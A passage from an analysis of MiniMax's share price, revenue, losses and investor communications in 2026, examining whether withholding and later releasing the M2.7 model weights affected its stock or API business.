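MiniMax's shares peaked before it withheld M2.7's weights. They rose by 24% on 9 March and by another 22% on 10 March, when they briefly reached HK$1,286. CnTechPost (*MiniMax shares surge in Hong Kong as OpenClaw boom drives token usage*, 2026) and Jiang (*MiniMax shares surge as OpenClaw boom fuels AI rally*) both linked the rise to the popularity of the agent program OpenClaw. MiniMax's main model at the time was M2.5, which anyone could download.

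By early April, with M2.7's weights still private, the share price was 22% below its 10 March close. The 475% rise therefore can't have been a reward for withholding the weights. The fall doesn't show that investors disliked the decision either, because a share that has gained half its value in two days may well drop again without any news.

MiniMax published the weights on a Sunday, so investors could first respond on Monday 13 April. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) reported that the company was worth HK$263.5 billion by early June, or about HK$840 a share. That was 12% less than in early April, but too much had happened in between to attribute the fall to the release of the weights.

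Even the price changes on 18 March and 13 April alone could not settle the matter, because each combined investors' reactions to two pieces of news. On 18 March they learned that MiniMax had a better model and that nobody could download it. On 13 April they learned that the weights were free to download but that businesses needed permission to use them. Reports of the release had also been circulating for three weeks by then, so some investors had probably already traded on them.

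The delay put little money at stake compared with MiniMax's market value of $38 billion. If its API and enterprise revenue had come in evenly over the first half of 2026, 25 days of it would have been about $10 million, or less than 0.03% of that value. Investors therefore had reason to move the price noticeably only if they thought MiniMax was changing its policy permanently. Even a 5% reaction would have been hard to identify in a share that had recently moved by more than 20% on two consecutive days.

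Most of MiniMax's share price gains after the launches of M2.5 and M4 were specific to the company, judging by comparisons with Zhipu and Hong Kong's technology index, which would also have moved on sector-wide news. On 16 February, four days after M2.5 launched, MiniMax rose 25% and Zhipu 4.7%, according to Bloomberg's *MiniMax shares surge 25% in HK as optimism over Chinese AI* (2026). On 4 December, the day after M4 launched, MiniMax closed more than 17% higher while the Hang Seng Tech Index fell 1.38%, according to 第一财经's *港股收盘丨恒指跌1.17% MINIMAX-W收涨超17%* (2026).

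M2.5's weights were public by 16 February, whereas MiniMax had only promised to release M4's. According to AGI-Signal, Zhipu's shares rose more than 38% on the day in February when it revealed that an anonymous model was GLM-5. Zhipu released that model under the MIT licence. Investors have bought shares after strong new models came out, whether or not the weights were public. The quality of the model seems to matter more to them than access to its weights, though they may still care about both.

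### Revenue and losses

MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists revenue of $79.0 million for 2025. Consumer products such as the video service Hailuo and the character-chat app Talkie brought in 67.2% of it, and the API and other business services brought in 32.8%. The weights therefore mattered directly to less than a third of revenue, and that part also included speech and video models.

The balance had reversed by mid-2026, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The table's figures for the second half of 2025 are the full-year figures minus the first-half figures.

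| $ million | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30.4 | 48.6 | 116.6 |
| – consumer products | 21.2 | 31.9 | 42.6 |
| – API and business services | 9.2 | 16.8 | 73.9 |
| Gross margin | 12.1% | 33.7% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | 124.3 | 128.4 | 296.9 |
| Loss | 402.2 | 1,469.4 | 358.0 |
| Adjusted loss | 138.7 | 112.1 | 293.0 |

Most of MiniMax's $1,871.6 million loss in 2025 is an accounting effect. Before the listing, its early investors held preferred shares, which the company had to record as a debt at their current value. As MiniMax became more valuable, this debt grew, and the company booked the $1,589.9 million increase as a loss without paying anyone. The preferred shares became ordinary shares at the listing. The adjusted loss, which leaves out such revaluations, share-based pay and the cost of the listing, is a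 better measure of how much the business was losing.

MiniMax's API and business revenue more than quadrupled from one half-year to the next. For most of the later period, customers could also get its newest main model elsewhere. The company withheld M2.7's weights for 25 days and M3's for 11, a total of 36 out of 181 days. Usage was also growing before MiniMax withheld M2.7's weights in March, with customers using more than six times as many tokens per day on its M2 models in February 2026 as in December, although the weights of the main M2 models were public.

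Open weights evidently did not stop the API business from growing very quickly, though it might have grown even faster if outside hosts could not have offered the same models. MiniMax does not report revenue by model or by month, so the accounts can't show whether sales jumped during the 25 days when the weights were withheld.

The extra sales brought in little profit after the cost of running the models. MiniMax's gross margin fell to 17.9%, about half that of the previous six months, as the API became the larger part of the business. The company described the margin as an improvement because it was comparing it with the same period a year earlier.

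CIW put MiniMax's gross margin at 69.4% for the first nine months of 2025. This can't be right for the whole company, because MiniMax reported direct costs of 76.7% of revenue for those months in a draft of its prospectus, which leaves a margin of 23.3%. CIW's figure may refer to the API business alone.

M2.7 may have been more profitable than the average. According to TMTPost's summary of a Bank of America report, the model eventually earned a margin of over 40% on the cost of running it. Its weights were public for 50 of its 75 days as MiniMax's flagship. If the margin figure is correct, competition from other companies hosting the model did not prevent a reasonable margin.

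The losses come mainly from research and development, which cost two and a half times MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2026. Withholding the weights could have done little to reduce those losses. Even if it had doubled API and business revenue over those six months, the extra $73.9 million would have added about $13 million in gross profit at the company's average margin, compared with an adjusted loss of $293 million.

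MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June and raised about $2 billion more in July. Together, these would cover more than five years of losses at the first-half rate, though its spending is rising quickly. In the short term, the company depended more on investors' willingness to fund it than on income from any one model.

### What MiniMax told investors about open weights

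Before its listing, MiniMax was already publishing its weights, and it warned investors that competitors could use its open-source technology to develop rival products, which might reduce demand for its own. CIW made essentially the same commercial argument in April.

MiniMax used "proprietary" differently from CIW. In the draft prospectus, MiniMax described its "proprietary foundation model suite, led by MiniMax-M2", although M2's weights were already public. It apparently meant only that it had developed the models itself. MiniMax was clearer about M1, which it called "open-source" in the summary for investors.

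The draft also describes fixed-price licences for companies that wanted to run MiniMax's models on their own systems. A customer has less reason to pay for a licence if it can download a similar model and use it commercially for free. M2.7's April licence removed that free alternative for the newest model, which fits the view that MiniMax was putting a price on commercial use.

About two weeks before M2.7's launch, Yan Junjie told investors on a call after the 2025 results that MiniMax would keep its open-source approach to attract outside developers, the American broadcaster KELO reported. He did not promise to publish every model or to do so immediately. Still, investors on the call had no reason to expect the next model to arrive without weights. Yan's statement is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to close the company's models, but it fits Ryan Lee's account of an internal disagreement.

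MiniMax published its annual report on 22 April, ten days after it released the weights. The business review and outlook cover events up to February 2026 but do not mention M2.7 or open weights. MiniMax probably wrote most of this text for its March results, before the launch.

The outlook defines the value of an AI platform company as "Intelligence Density x Token Throughput". Token throughput is the amount of text the models process, and MiniMax wrote that it would expand its own throughput capacity. A company that measures its value this way has a reason to keep customers on its own servers, even if it also wants developers to try its models elsewhere.

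In its August interim results, MiniMax presented open weights as an advantage. It told investors that publishing the video model H3 would widen "the paths for enterprise deployment and developer innovation". It also discussed M3, but not the release of its weights, and did not mention M2.7. MiniMax is not known to have ever told shareholders that it was withholding a model to increase revenue.

### From the lock-up to December

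Early shareholders usually have to wait for a set period after a listing before they can sell. This lock-up ended on 9 July for nearly 146 million MiniMax shares, almost half of the company. TMTPost valued these shares at about HK$49 billion. The founders agreed to wait another 12 months, and several large investors said they did not plan to sell.

The price had already fallen by more than half since early June. Investors who expected a large number of shares to come onto the market had a reason to sell beforehand, although MiniMax also published M3's weights during those weeks. On 14 July the company completed a sale of 35.6 million new shares at HK$268 each, below the lowest price the stock had reached by midday on 9 July.

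In early July, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Citi all recommended buying, with price targets between HK$500 and HK$860. The share price recovered a little in the summer and stood at HK$314 on 27 August, after the interim results, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue* (2026). By 2 December it had dropped to about HK$111, a third below the offer price.

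Zhipu's share price suggests that open weights are not to blame for this fall. Zhipu was trading at about HK$400 early on 4 December, up 14%, according to Now Finance, a Hong Kong financial news service. 第一财经's *港股午盘｜恒指跌0.61% MINIMAX-W涨超27%* (2026) reported that it had lost that gain by midday, which implies a price of about HK$350. That is about three times Zhipu's offer price of HK$116.20, even though Zhipu has released several of its main models on more generous terms than MiniMax's. Zhipu also has a larger API business, which probably matters more to investors than its licences.

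MiniMax's shares rose 19% on 3 December on rumours of M4. 李澤銘, investment director at Blue Water Capital, told Now Finance that the price had been very depressed and that investors who had bet on a further fall were closing their positions. He saw no clear improvement in the underlying business. The next day the shares gained as much as 48% before losing most of it. They closed at about HK$155, judging by the percentage change in 第一财经's *MINIMAX-W涨超8%* (2026).

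Investors bought shares although they could expect M4's weights to become public. On the morning of 4 December, *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (每日经济新闻, 2026) described how companies could train the model for their own work after the release. *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* (伊万, 2026) reported that the price had reached HK$175.20 by midday on 7 December. MiniMax joined the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index that day, so funds that track the index also had to buy its shares.

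At that price MiniMax was worth HK$61.8 billion, or about $7.9 billion. Its revenue in the 12 months to June was $165 million, so the ratio of market value to sales had dropped from about 480 to 48.

The low share price puts MiniMax under a pressure it did not face in March. In July it borrowed HK$6.5 billion (about $830 million) by selling bonds due in 2027, which holders can exchange for shares at HK$335 each. They have no reason to do so while the shares trade at about half that price. Unless the share price nearly doubles, MiniMax will have to repay the money or refinance the debt, and it will be setting prices for M4 and its successors in the meantime.
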